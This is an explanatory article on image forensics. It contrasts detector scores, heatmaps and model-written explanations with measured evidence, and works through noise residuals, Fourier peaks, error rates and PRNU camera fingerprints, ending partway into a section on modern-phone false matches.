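# Explaining Image Forensics by Measured Evidence: Sensor Noise, Frequency Traces and Lighting Geometry

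## What does it mean to explain a forensic decision by measured evidence?

Image forensics is the examination of pictures for signs that they were altered or generated by a computer program. Analysts study the pixels because anyone can falsify a file's date and camera details, and social networks routinely delete them. The field was at least fifteen years old when Verdoliva (2020) reviewed it in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, and for most of that time it relied on hand-built measurements of noise, compression traces or shadows. Much of the work has since passed to learned detectors, which are programs trained on large sets of genuine and false pictures to score an image, or a region of it, as genuine or manipulated. Many are very accurate on the pictures their makers test them with, but they mostly don't give a reason that a journalist, a judge or the person accused of fakery could check.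 According to *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a review of explainable detection, a court needs a verifiable chain of evidence and can do little with a probability alone.

### One photograph, four kinds of output

In *How To Spot Fake AI Photos* (2025), Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, asks the audience to imagine being a senior officer who receives a grainy photograph of four captured soldiers and a threat to execute them in ten minutes. The officer needs to know whether the photograph is real. Suppose the officer has four tools.

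The simplest detectors return only a number, such as a 97 percent likelihood that an image is AI-generated. The officer cannot tell what the number is based on, which matters because detectors sometimes flag genuine material. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a café video in 2026 to counter rumours of his death, users on X shared a 96.9 percent score from the detector Hive as proof that the video was fake. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, report that other pictures of the café confirmed the video, and suspect that a light filter blurring the background triggered the detector. The score alone could not have revealed this. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, describes a similar dispute over still images. Google's detector labelled five pictures from politicians as made or edited with AI,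 but the people who had posted them said they were not. A label alone gives no evidence for settling such a dispute.

A heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced a detector, at least shows the officer where to look. But if it glows red over one soldier's hands, it doesn't show whether the problem is the noise, the blur or the anatomy. If a program generated the whole picture, the traces may run across the entire frame, with no region to single out. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) adds that different heatmap methods often mark different parts of the same image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for faked photographs in marketplace reviews, warns that a map can also look smooth and convincing while being unrelated to what the detector responds to.

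The officer could instead get a fluent paragraph from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Sample output from *REVEAL* (2025), one such system, mentions "abnormal concentrations of high or low frequencies". This doesn't specify which frequencies are abnormal, by how much, or compared with what norm, so a second analyst has no measurement to repeat, and the same words would fit almost any picture. In *EviDet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which name what actually produced the decision. They argue that a wrong verdict does more damage when it comes with a convincing but unsupported explanation, because people are less likely to catch the mistake.

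A measured finding might read (with invented figures): "Subtracting the picture's visible content leaves a faint pattern that repeats every 8 pixels. It is 14 times as strong as patterns at neighbouring intervals. In 2,000 unedited phone photographs saved at the same JPEG quality, the highest ratio was 3. Many image generators build their pictures by enlarging a small code eightfold, which can leave a pattern at this interval."

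That is an evidence-centric explanation, Boato and colleagues' term for an account that identifies the signal found, describes how the analyst or program measured it, and explains why the result points to manipulation. Here the signal is the repeating pattern, the measurement is the ratio of 14, and the reason is the gap between 14 and 3 together with a known mechanism that would produce it. The reference value matters because, without genuine photographs for comparison, a ratio of 14 is hardly more informative than "abnormal".

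The signal can also be geometric. Farid also checked the perspective and shadows in the hostage picture. According to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025), lines that should have met at one vanishing point did not, and the shadows did not agree with real-world physics.

An explanation based on measured evidence can be wrong, since the analyst may have picked unsuitable reference photographs or missed an innocent cause of the pattern. But the claim is specific enough that someone else can test it and find the error. Boato and colleagues also expect quantified evidence to hold up better against deliberate attack, though theirs is a position article and doesn't test this prediction with an experiment.

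### Why cameras and generators leave different traces

According to Farid's *From the darkroom to generative AI*, forensic methods model the path of light through the whole process of making an image and quantify the regularities that a fake disrupts.

A camera lens bends each colour of light by a slightly different amount, so the red, green and blue versions of the scene do not quite line up away from the centre. The light then passes through the colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters that lets each pixel of the sensor record only one colour. The camera calculates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Because the mosaic repeats at a fixed interval, so do the correlations that this calculation introduces. Small manufacturing differences also make some pixels respond more strongly to light than others, in the same places in every shot. Analysts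 can estimate this pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), from a set of pictures and use it as a camera fingerprint.

Software then processes the captured image. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) lists the usual steps, including white balance, noise removal, demosaicing, colour conversion, tone adjustment and JPEG compression. Several of these steps mix neighbouring pixels, so noise that was independent between pixels at capture becomes correlated. JPEG also processes the picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid along their borders. Recent phones depart from this sequence. For example, *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) describes a noise pattern that iPhones add to pictures taken in portrait mode, which can cause false matches between a photograph and a camera.

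An image generator has no lens and no sensor. Most large generators work on a compressed version of the picture, as Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models*. Developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses pictures into a small code and a decoder turns the code back into pixels. In one common setup, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, which is 196,608 numbers, shrinks to a code of 4,096. To make a new picture, the generator starts from a random code, removes noise from it over some 20 to 50 steps guided by the user's text, and passes the result to the decoder. The decoder has to produce 48 numbers for each one it receives, and it uses the same enlarging operations at every position in the frame, which is likely to create a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval.

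*An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes generating images in compressed form as the standard approach for large systems, including the FLUX and Seedream families. But some newer generators, such as HiDream-O1-Image, work on pixels directly, so an explanation that relies on a decoder would be wrong for their images.

A composite, an image made by inserting part of one picture into another, contains regions with different histories. If a forger pastes in a soldier from another camera model's photograph, the demosaicing pattern changes at the soldier's outline. The JPEG blocks of the insert typically do not line up with those around it. When the forger saves the result, the background shows signs of double compression that the insert lacks. The analyst can therefore use the rest of the picture as a reference for the suspect region. A picture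 generated whole by a program has no such internal contrast, so the analyst has to take the reference from a collection of genuine photographs.

AI editing tools fall between these cases. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, point out that tools that follow written instructions re-create the entire image even for a local change, so there is no pasted patch or boundary to find.

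### The noise residual and the Fourier spectrum

Most of these traces are far weaker than the visible scene, so analysts remove the scene first. They run a denoising filter over the image I to get a smoothed copy D(I), then subtract that copy from I, which leaves the noise residual R = I − D(I).

*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden messages in images, uses a small filter that estimates each pixel from its eight neighbours. It doubles the sum of the four side neighbours, subtracts the four corner neighbours, and divides by four. In a patch of even grey at brightness 100, the estimate is (2 × 400 − 400) / 4 = 100. If the pixel's actual value is 104, the residual, which is the actual value minus the estimate, is 4. (The published filter gives the same number with the sign reversed.) If the patch instead brightens steadily from left to right,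 with columns at 98, 100 and 102, the estimate for the middle pixel is still 100, so smooth shading cancels out. Hair, foliage and slanting edges cancel less completely, and some of that detail remains in the residual. When many images from one source are available, averaging their residuals suppresses this detail and the random noise, and leaves whatever the residuals share.

To the eye a residual looks like grey static. Farid shows the residuals of a real and an AI-generated dog side by side, and they are hard to tell apart. The difference appears in the Fourier spectrum, which records how much of a signal repeats at each spatial frequency, that is, how many times a pattern recurs over a given distance. For a row of N values x₀, x₁, …, the strength at k waves across the row is the magnitude of

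F(k) = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N),

which is large when the values rise and fall in step with a wave of that frequency.

The eight residual values 3, −1, −1, −1, 3, −1, −1, −1 repeat every four pixels. Their strengths at one, two, three and four waves across the eight pixels are 0, 8, 0 and 8. The 8 at two waves comes from the four-pixel repeat, and the 8 at four waves is its overtone. Moving the second 3 one place to the left makes the spacing irregular and changes the strengths to 3.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 0, so the same energy is spread over more frequencies. Over the millions of pixels in a photograph, an irregular pattern spreads its energy over so many frequencies that each is weak, while a regular pattern concentrates it at a few, which appear as spectral peaks. In two dimensions, these peaks form the star-like pattern that Farid finds in the AI-generated dog and the hostage picture.

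A peak alone doesn't show that a generator made the picture, though. Demosaicing is periodic, so it produces peaks in ordinary photographs too, and JPEG's grid repeats every 8 pixels, which is also the factor by which many decoders enlarge their input. This is why the invented finding includes a comparison with photographs saved at the same JPEG quality.

### Error rates

How often does a measurement, or a learned detector's score, lead to the wrong verdict? Two figures are necessary. The true positive rate is the share of manipulated images that a detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags. Blachez and colleagues ran commercial detectors on 15 news photographs connected with the 2026 Iran war and on 15 versions that they had altered with AI to change the meaning. They counted any score of 50 percent or more as a flag. Four of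 the tools did as follows:

| Tool | Altered images flagged | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 15 of 15 (100%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| ZeroGPT | 14 of 15 (93%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| ScamAI | 12 of 15 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Sightengine | 5 of 15 (33%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |

Fifteen images is a small sample. A tool that catches 82 percent of altered images in the long run would catch all fifteen about one time in twenty. Even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when few images are altered. At AI or Not's rates, the tool would flag all 100 altered images in a set of 10,000 photographs, along with 660 genuine ones.

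Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose three manipulated images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the manipulated images and wrongly flags one genuine image. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three manipulated images and still flags one genuine image, while raising it to 0.65 catches two and flags no genuine images. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated image scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Here that holds for 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Since the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce more false alarms than a court would accept, a forensic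 user should also want the true positive rate at a stated, very low false positive rate.

### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

A detector might extract the residual, measure the strength of the peak at 8 pixels, and flag the image if the strength passes a threshold. That calculation is the explanation of its verdict. The uniforms and the barred window can affect the verdict only through that one number. If the verdict is wrong, the mistake lies in that measurement, so an analyst knows what to check. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* takes a similar view of sensor-noise methods, in which the explanation comes from the data and nobody has to interpret a complicated model.

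A learned detector's decision is usually explained after it has been made. In FOX, for example, Giakoumoglou and colleagues first train the detector and freeze it. A small vision-language model then receives the image, guidance derived from the detector's features, and the verdict in words, with an instruction to write the forensic explanation. Giakoumoglou and colleagues state that the guidance does not reconstruct the detector's internal reasoning. If the verdict is wrong, the model is still instructed to argue for it. They separate the two steps because training a single model to detect and to write tends to make it a worse detector. FOX reaches a mean AUC of 0.974 on 14 generators that were not included in its training.

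Kuturin and colleagues' detector scored 0.9999 on held-out images, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing would score about 0.09 here. Their genuine photographs were WebP files and their synthetic images were JPEGs. When they re-encoded the synthetic images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The model had mostly been recognising file formats, so an explanation based on its attention to lighting or skin texture would have been false. To catch such errors, researchers remove the feature named in an explanation and check whether the score changes.

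Zhang and colleagues' detector learns a map of image patches that feeds directly into its verdict. They train it so that keeping only the marked patches preserves a "fake" verdict and suppressing them weakens it. This ties the explanation much more closely to the decision, but the explanation still consists of places in the picture, without a physical quantity that an analyst could measure again.

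Built-in methods aren't used throughout mainly because they are fragile. Boato and colleagues note that hand-built measurements suffer badly from resizing and repeated compression, which are routine on social media, and learned detectors can do substantially better there. A built-in method might well find nothing in the officer's photograph, which came through social media, and Farid stresses that an absence of traces does not prove a picture real.

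## How is a camera's sensor fingerprint measured, and what does a match or a gap show?

Courts already accept the comparison of a photograph's noise with a camera's PRNU pattern. Analysts use it to test whether a particular camera took a picture, and whether part of a picture came from somewhere else. Tian, Nunes and colleagues (2026), a team that includes forensic practitioners, report in *Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* that international courts have so far relied on the traditional version, which involves no machine learning. That version is a short series of calculations, and a second analyst can repeat every step.

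### Why the pattern multiplies the light

Each pixel on a sensor is a patch of silicon that turns photons into electrons. The patches differ slightly in size and the silicon isn't perfectly uniform, so one pixel may produce 1 percent more electrons than its neighbour under the same light. The excess is proportional to the light, so on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, that pixel reads 2 levels too high at a brightness of 200 and only 0.2 too high at a brightness of 20.

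Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, expresses this in a model of the sensor's output, which in simplified form is

recorded image = L + LK + noise.

Here L is the light a perfect sensor would have recorded, and K is a table with one number for each pixel. Each pixel's light is multiplied by its own K. The oversensitive pixel above has K = 0.01, and one that is 1 percent too weak has K = −0.01. The full model also includes a constant offset and the dark current, which is made up of electrons that heat frees even when no light arrives. Both add to the reading instead of multiplying it. They matter mostly in long exposures of dark scenes, and analysts count them as noise in ordinary photographs.

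The fingerprint is very faint. In an evenly lit patch of middle grey, the average square of LK is about 0.5, so a typical pixel is off by 0.7 of a brightness level, or roughly half a percent. But a sensor has millions of pixels, each with its own deviation, and even two cameras of the same model have unrelated patterns. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025), a review of ways to date photographs, contrasts PRNU with single-pixel defects, which accumulate as a sensor ages and can help to date a picture. PRNU should stay the same throughout the camera's life.

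### Estimating the fingerprint from known pictures

The analyst begins with the noise residual, which the fingerprint literature usually writes as W = I − F(I), with F for the denoising filter. The usual filter works on wavelet coefficients, numbers that record how much detail the picture has at one place, one scale and one direction. Tian and colleagues describe how it shrinks each fine-detail coefficient by the factor

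v / (v + n),

where v is the estimated variance of the scene's own detail around that place and n is the assumed variance of the noise. The shrunken coefficients make up the smooth copy, and the residual receives the remainder. In a clear sky v is close to 0, so nearly all the fine detail, fingerprint included, passes into the residual. In a hedge, v might be 900 against a noise variance of 9. The factor is then 0.99, and the residual receives only 1 percent of the detail.

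The residual of one picture is roughly W = IK + E, where E is everything else: random noise plus remains of the scene. (The recorded image I can stand in for L because the two are so nearly equal.) Dividing by the brightness gives W/I = K + E/I, so each picture offers an estimate of K, and the error is smaller where the picture is brighter. Weighting each estimate by the square of the brightness and averaging over the camera's known pictures gives

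K = ΣWI / ΣI².

This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of K that makes the observed residuals most probable if E follows a bell curve. Suppose a pixel's true K is 0.01 and its brightness in three pictures is 200, 100 and 50. Its residuals would be 2, 1 and 0.5 without noise, but the analyst measures 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A plain average of the three ratios W/I gives 0.0158, because the ratio from the darkest picture is 0.03, three times the true value. The weighted formula gives 625 / 52,500 = 0.0119, which is much closer.

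Measuring K takes more than one picture. If E is typically 3 levels (an assumed figure) and the brightness is 150, one picture gives each K with an error of about 0.02, nearly four times the typical size of K. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, to 0.0045 with twenty and 0.0028 with fifty. Published advice covers much the same range. Farid's *Photo Forensics* (2015) recommends 10 to 20 pictures. Fridrich finds that as few as 20 ordinary photographs may be enough, or about half as many if they show plain sky. The ideal picture is an out-of-focus shot of a bright, cloudy sky that is not overexposed, because it is bright and has no texture.

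An analyst can estimate a camera's fingerprint without the camera, using pictures that certainly came from it. The source has to be certain because a folder from a suspect's phone may include pictures that friends sent, and these would dilute the estimate or mix in another sensor's pattern.

Some of what survives the averaging is not unique to the sensor. Demosaicing, JPEG compression and the sensor's readout circuits leave patterns, called non-unique artefacts, that other cameras of the same design share. Analysts try to remove them in two steps. They first subtract the average of each row and each column from K, separately for each of the four positions in the repeating colour mosaic, which removes stripes and the regular pattern of demosaicing. They then suppress the peaks in K's Fourier spectrum, since a true fingerprint is irregular and should have none. *Camera Fingerprint*, the Binghamton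 University page on which the method's inventors describe their code, warns that skipping the Fourier step significantly lowers the scores and increases the error rates.

### The correlation and the PCE

If the camera took the picture, the picture's residual W should contain the pattern IK, which is the fingerprint scaled by the picture's brightness. The analyst computes the correlation between W and IK over all pixels. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, but even a true match can give a small value such as 0.02, because most of the residual is other noise.

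Whether 0.02 is meaningful depends on how large a correlation chance alone would produce. The analyst finds out from the same picture, by sliding the fingerprint sideways and up or down and computing the correlation again at every displacement. A real match exists only at the correct alignment, so the other values show the level of chance agreement. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) compares the two:

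PCE = (correlation at the peak)² / (average squared correlation elsewhere).

The average leaves out a small area around the peak. If the correlation at zero displacement is 0.02 and its root-mean-square value elsewhere is 0.002, the PCE is 0.0004 / 0.000004 = 100, and the peak is ten times as high as a typical chance value. The usual threshold for declaring a match is a PCE of 60, which corresponds to a peak about 7.7 times as high as a typical chance value.

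This score depends strongly on the number of pixels. For unrelated noise, the typical chance correlation is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so a value of 0.002 corresponds to a picture of 250,000 pixels, such as 500 by 500. In a picture of four million pixels, chance correlations would be around 0.0005, and the same correlation of 0.02 would give a PCE of 1,600. In a patch of 128 by 128 pixels, it would give only 6.6. A correlation that is very strong evidence in a full-size photograph can therefore be too weak to count as evidence in a thumbnail.

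Dividing by the correlations at other displacements also gives some protection against shared patterns. Suppose two cameras have unrelated fingerprints but share a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels in both directions, and this pattern alone produces a correlation of 0.02. It produces the same correlation at every displacement by a multiple of 8 in both directions, which is one displacement in 64. The average squared correlation elsewhere rises from 0.000004 to about 0.00001, and the PCE falls from 100 to 39, below the threshold. An irregular shared pattern would not lower the PCE in this way, because it would line up only once, as a true fingerprint does.

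### How often the test is wrong

Researchers at Binghamton University developed the method in the mid-2000s. In *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) used correlation to find forged regions, where the sensor's noise pattern is missing. In *Determining image origin and integrity using sensor noise*, Chen, Fridrich and colleagues (2008) treated camera identification and forgery detection together and tested how well both worked after JPEG compression, brightness correction, resizing and denoising.

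Measuring how often an unrelated camera matches an image by accident takes more than a handful of cameras. For *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) downloaded pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr instead of buying thousands of cameras. They tested 1,024,050 images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models, without searching for cropping or resizing. At a threshold of 60, the test missed the right camera for 2.4 percent of images. It wrongly matched an image to another camera in 0.0024 percent of comparisons, or about one in 42,000.

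That false-match rate is low but far higher than chance noise would produce. If chance correlations follow a bell curve, a PCE of 60 should arise at a single alignment about 5 times in 10¹⁵. Trying ten million alignments per picture would raise that to about 5 in 100 million, and the measured rate is about 500 times as high as that. Most of the false matches presumably have another cause, such as shared patterns that survived the clean-up. Some may be errors in the collection, since a Flickr user can upload a picture from a borrowed camera. An analyst who quoted the bell-curve probability would greatly overstate the strength of a match.

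The risk of a false match also depends on how many cameras the analyst tries. A rate of one false match in 42,000 comparisons is reassuring when the analyst tests only one suspect's camera. An investigator who searches a database of 100,000 fingerprints should expect two or three false matches for each picture, even if the right camera isn't in the database.

The Flickr pictures were taken before phones processed photographs as heavily as they do now. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, report that on 30 recent phones a threshold of 60 no longer separates true matches from false ones, because phones of the same model share more than their sensors' design. An attacker can also forge a match by copying a fingerprint into another picture, yet examiners routinely treat a high PCE as strong evidence of common origin, as Geradts (2026) notes in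 *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*.

Even a true match provides evidence about the sensor but little about the scene. A photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture carries the genuine fingerprint of the camera that took it, and so does a photograph of a scene staged with actors.

### Cropping, resizing and compression

The correlation works only if each pixel of the residual lines up with the matching entry of K. Cropping shifts the picture relative to the fingerprint and resizing changes the pixel spacing, so after either one, correlating the two without realigning them gives a result no better than chance. The fingerprint may still be there, but the analyst has to search for the shift or scale that lines it up again.

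For a cropped picture, the analyst looks for the highest correlation across all displacements that a crop could have caused. For a picture that may also have been shrunk, Fridrich tries a series of scales, 1/(1 + 0.005k) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which starts at 1, 0.995, 0.990 and reaches one half after 200 steps. At each scale, the analyst enlarges the picture to the original size that scale implies, computes the residual's correlation with K at every possible crop position, and records the PCE. The PCE stays at noise level until the scale is almost exactly right and then jumps. In Fridrich's example, it jumps near 0.51, the picture's true scale. Because the PCE does not rise gradually towards the peak, the analyst must try the whole grid.

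Each alignment tried adds another chance of a false match, so a wider search needs a higher threshold. On the bell-curve model, a single alignment needs a PCE of about 18 to keep the chance of a false match at one in 100,000. A search of 200 million alignments needs a PCE of about 55 for the same chance. When a search succeeds, the position of the peak also shows how much someone cropped and shrank the picture.

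Fridrich tested this search on 720 photographs taken indoors and outdoors over four years with a four-megapixel Canon G2. A program cropped each one by a random amount, up to half in each dimension, shrank it by a random factor down to one half, and saved it as a JPEG of quality 85. In the harshest case, only about 250,000 of the four million pixels remained. The search identified the camera in all but two pictures, both heavily textured. None of 915 pictures from more than 100 other cameras matched, but that sample was too small to confirm the intended false-match rate of one in 100,000. The fingerprint was excellent because it came from 30 uncompressed pictures of blue sky, and an analyst working from someone's holiday photographs would have a poorer one.

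Shrinking an image weakens the evidence even when the analyst finds the right scale. If both dimensions halve and the correlation stays the same, the PCE falls to a quarter, because a quarter of the pixels remain. JPEG compression then reduces the correlation too, because it discards fine detail, which makes up most of the fingerprint. A large original may score so far above 60 that the loss doesn't matter, but a small copy that has been shared repeatedly may have no detectable fingerprint left.

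Goljan, Chen and colleagues (2016) show in *Effect of Compression on Sensor-Fingerprint Based Camera Identification* that when the analyst estimates K from compressed reference pictures, the scores of unrelated cameras follow a different distribution. The analyst must then adjust the threshold to keep the same false-match rate. A threshold of 60 is a convention tested under particular conditions, so a report should give the error rate for reference pictures like those in the case.

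Other geometric changes need their own search. Many compact cameras straighten the curved lines that a zoom lens produces, and the correction varies with the focal length. A picture taken at one zoom setting may therefore not line up with a fingerprint estimated at another, even though both came from the same sensor.

### How a missing fingerprint locates an edit

A composite usually contains the right fingerprint everywhere except in the insert. A soldier cut from another camera's photograph carries that sensor's pattern. A soldier copied from elsewhere in the same photograph carries the right sensor's pattern in the wrong place, so it matches the local part of K just as poorly. This test needs the camera's fingerprint, but it doesn't need a visible boundary, unlike the search for a jump in demosaicing or JPEG blocks.

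Chen, Fridrich and colleagues (2007), in *Imaging Sensor Noise as Digital X-Ray for Revealing Forgeries*, slide a window of 128 by 128 pixels across the image and compute the correlation between W and IK inside it. The size is a compromise, because correlations fluctuate too much in smaller windows and larger windows blur the outline of the edit.

A low correlation in a window isn't enough to show an edit, because some parts of genuine photographs lose the fingerprint too:

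- **Dark areas.** The fingerprint is a share of the light, so at a brightness of 10 a typical deviation is about 0.05 of a level, far less than the rounding to whole levels in an ordinary image file.
- **Overexposed areas.** A pixel that has reached 255 reads 255 whatever its sensitivity. On the cameras that Chen and colleagues examined, the fingerprint starts to fade at a brightness of around 240 to 250.
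- **Heavy texture.** In the hedge described earlier, the residual receives 1 percent of the fine detail. A scene detail of strength 30 leaves 0.3 behind, while a fingerprint deviation of 0.7 leaves 0.007, so remains of the leaves swamp the fingerprint.
- **Areas flattened by compression.** Strong JPEG compression can wipe out all fine variation in a smooth wall or sky, which would otherwise be the best place to find the fingerprint.

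Chen and colleagues therefore predict what the correlation should be if the window is genuine. They measure each window's brightness, its texture, the share of it that compression has flattened, and a combination of texture and brightness. A formula with 15 coefficients turns these measurements into an expected correlation. They fit it to more than 30,000 overlapping windows from 20 unedited pictures taken with the same camera, though 8 varied pictures can be enough. If the suspect image is a JPEG, the training pictures should have about the same quality setting. The fit also shows how widely the correlations of genuine windows scatter around the prediction.

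The program first flags any window whose correlation is below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at twice the standard deviation of correlations with pictures from other cameras. It then works out how often a genuine window of the same kind would also fall below that threshold, and removes the flag if the rate is more than 1 percent.

In an invented example, correlations with unrelated pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a window of this size, so the threshold is 0.016. A patch of bright, smooth wall has an expected correlation of 0.15, give or take 0.03, but measures 0.004. A genuine patch like this would fall below the threshold only a few times in a million, so the program keeps the flag. A dark jacket beside it also measures 0.004, but its expected correlation is 0.02, give or take 0.01. Genuine patches like that would fall below the threshold about a third of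 the time, so the program clears the flag.

The finding about the wall is a complete evidence-centric explanation. An analyst could write: "The camera's fingerprint is missing from this area. The correlation is 0.004, and 99 percent of comparable areas in this camera's unedited pictures reach at least 0.08." For the jacket, the analyst could say only that the test cannot tell whether the fingerprint is present. A map that marks only the flagged areas would show the jacket the same way as areas where the fingerprint is present, so a careful report would use three categories: fingerprint present, fingerprint missing, and areas the test cannot decide.

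Chen and colleagues made 345 forgeries by pasting rectangles from other cameras' pictures into photographs from one Canon G2. The sides of the rectangles ranged from 228 to 512 pixels. The results were:

| JPEG quality of the forgery | Forgeries with at least two-thirds of the insert found | Forgeries with a wrongly marked area larger than 20% of the insert |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85% | 23% |
| 75 | 73% | 21% |

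Most of the wrongly marked pixels lay around the edge of the insert, because a window centred just outside the insert still covers part of it and the program slightly widens each marked region at the end. The outline on the map is therefore approximate. The few inserts that the program largely missed contained large dark regions.

They also ran the program on more than 400 unedited pictures from three cameras. All the false alarms fell in places that combined overexposed background with dark objects, such as white sky seen through black branches, where the prediction evidently set the expected correlation too high. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pictures were affected, so the experiment doesn't yield a false positive rate for whole images. An analyst can still look at a marked region to see whether it has this combination.

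Later processing of the composite doesn't necessarily hide the gap. Fridrich covered a girl in an Olympus photograph with pieces of house siding, then tested the forgery after JPEG compression at quality 75, denoising, a change of brightness curve, and shrinking to 60 percent of its size. The last three also included JPEG compression at quality 90. The program found the region every time, though Fridrich first enlarged the shrunken copy back to its known original size. This is one picture with a large, well-lit edit, so it shows that detection can survive such processing but not how often it does.

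Some edits leave no gap. Changing the colour, brightness or sharpness of an area keeps the sensor's pattern in place, and Fridrich gives the example of a stain recoloured to look like blood. The program also misses very small edits because it discards any marked region with fewer pixels than a 64 by 64 square, which could be a whole face in a shrunken copy of a group photograph.

### When the whole picture lacks the fingerprint

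Suppose someone claims that a certain camera took a picture, and the PCE against that camera's fingerprint is 3. The simplest explanation is that a different camera took it. A picture from a generator would give the same result, because it never passed through a sensor. A genuine picture from the claimed camera would too if it were too dark, too textured, too small or too heavily compressed, or if someone had rotated or stretched it in a way the analyst's search didn't cover. In the Flickr test, which used full-size pictures, 2.4 percent of images failed to match their own camera. A small copy from a messaging app would presumably fail more often.

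The analyst can narrow these possibilities with the correlation predictor, which estimates the score this camera should give for a picture with this brightness and texture. A stronger test is to take new pictures with the claimed camera, send them through the same app, and check whether the fingerprint survives. If these control pictures all score above 200 and the disputed one scores 3, it is very doubtful that the claimed camera took it. That still doesn't show that a program generated the picture, since a picture from any of millions of other cameras would also get a similarly low score.

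The test needs a camera to compare against. Every sensor leaves a PRNU pattern, but the pattern looks like random noise, and the only known way to recognise it by this method is to correlate it with an estimate of the same K. An analyst therefore can't check whether an image has a PRNU pattern without a reference. Neither the residual of an unknown phone's photograph nor that of a generated picture matches any fingerprint in the analyst's collection.

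The officer with the hostage photograph has no camera to examine and no set of pictures known to come from it. If the captors had released several photographs, the analyst could compare them with one another, which Fridrich calls device linking. This method correlates the residuals of two pictures directly, after allowing for possible cropping and resizing, and a sharp peak suggests that one sensor took both pictures. The comparison is harder than matching a picture to a good fingerprint, because both residuals are noisy. If one of the linked pictures also turned up on a known person's account, the analyst would have a lead to a particular camera.

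## Can a sensor fingerprint still single out one modern phone?

The fingerprint test assumes that, after the standard clean-up, whatever one camera's pictures have in common comes from its sensor. This was mostly true of older cameras, but phones now do far more to a picture before saving it. They merge several exposures, smooth away noise, combine neighbouring pixels and blur backgrounds, techniques known as computational photography. If one of these steps leaves the same faint pattern in pictures from every phone of a model, the clean-up may miss it.

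### Why a shared pattern raises the wrong phone's score

If phones A and B both add the same irregular pattern S to every picture, an analyst who averages the residuals of twenty pictures from B gets B's K with S mixed in, because S, like K, is the same in every picture. The residual of a picture from A also contains S, so it correlates with B's estimated fingerprint at the correct alignment, even though the two sensors' own fingerprints are unrelated. Since S is irregular, the PCE's denominator stays small and the score is high.

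Even a weak S can push the PCE above the usual threshold of 60. In a 12-megapixel photograph, where chance correlations are around 0.0003, a shared pattern that produces a correlation of only 0.01 gives a PCE of about 1,200. Adding more reference pictures doesn't help, because it sharpens the estimate of S as much as that of K.

### The first large test on newer devices

Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, found that this happens on devices people use. They downloaded more than 33,000 Flickr pictures from 45 phone models and 25 camera models. They built a fingerprint for each owner from 20 to 35 pictures, then compared it with the owner's other pictures and with pictures other people took on the same model. They made about 81,000 comparisons of the second kind, which should almost never give a PCE above 60.

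False positives were common for some models. The rate was 8.5 percent for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1 percent for the Samsung Galaxy S10 at 12 megapixels and 28.6 percent for the Huawei P20 Pro. Among dedicated cameras, it was 38 percent for the Leica Q2 and 99.2 percent for the Fujifilm X-T30. The rate in the 2009 Flickr test was 0.0024 percent. Other models did much better, including 11 of the 13 iPhone models, which had rates of 0.2 percent or less. The rate could also depend on resolution. For the Huawei Mate 20 Pro, it was 27.4 percent at 20 megapixels and zero at 40.

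The matching iPhone 11 Pro and Galaxy S10e pictures had location tags from places far apart, and the Fujifilm files recorded different serial numbers, so it is unlikely that the supposedly different owners were the same person or shared a device. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because pictures from the wrong device often scored well above the median for the right one.

Iuliani and colleagues could only partly explain the false matches. Those for the iPhone 11 Pro all involved three of the seven owners, and most of the pictures had metadata showing they were taken in portrait mode. For Samsung, they found no common setting, firmware or subject matter. Other researchers have since found the sources of several of the patterns.

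### Apple's background blur

In portrait mode, an iPhone takes an ordinary picture, estimates how far away each part of the scene is, and blurs the background in software. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes most of the natural noise and the PRNU with it. The background would then look unnaturally clean beside the sharp subject, so the phone adds artificial noise to the blurred areas.

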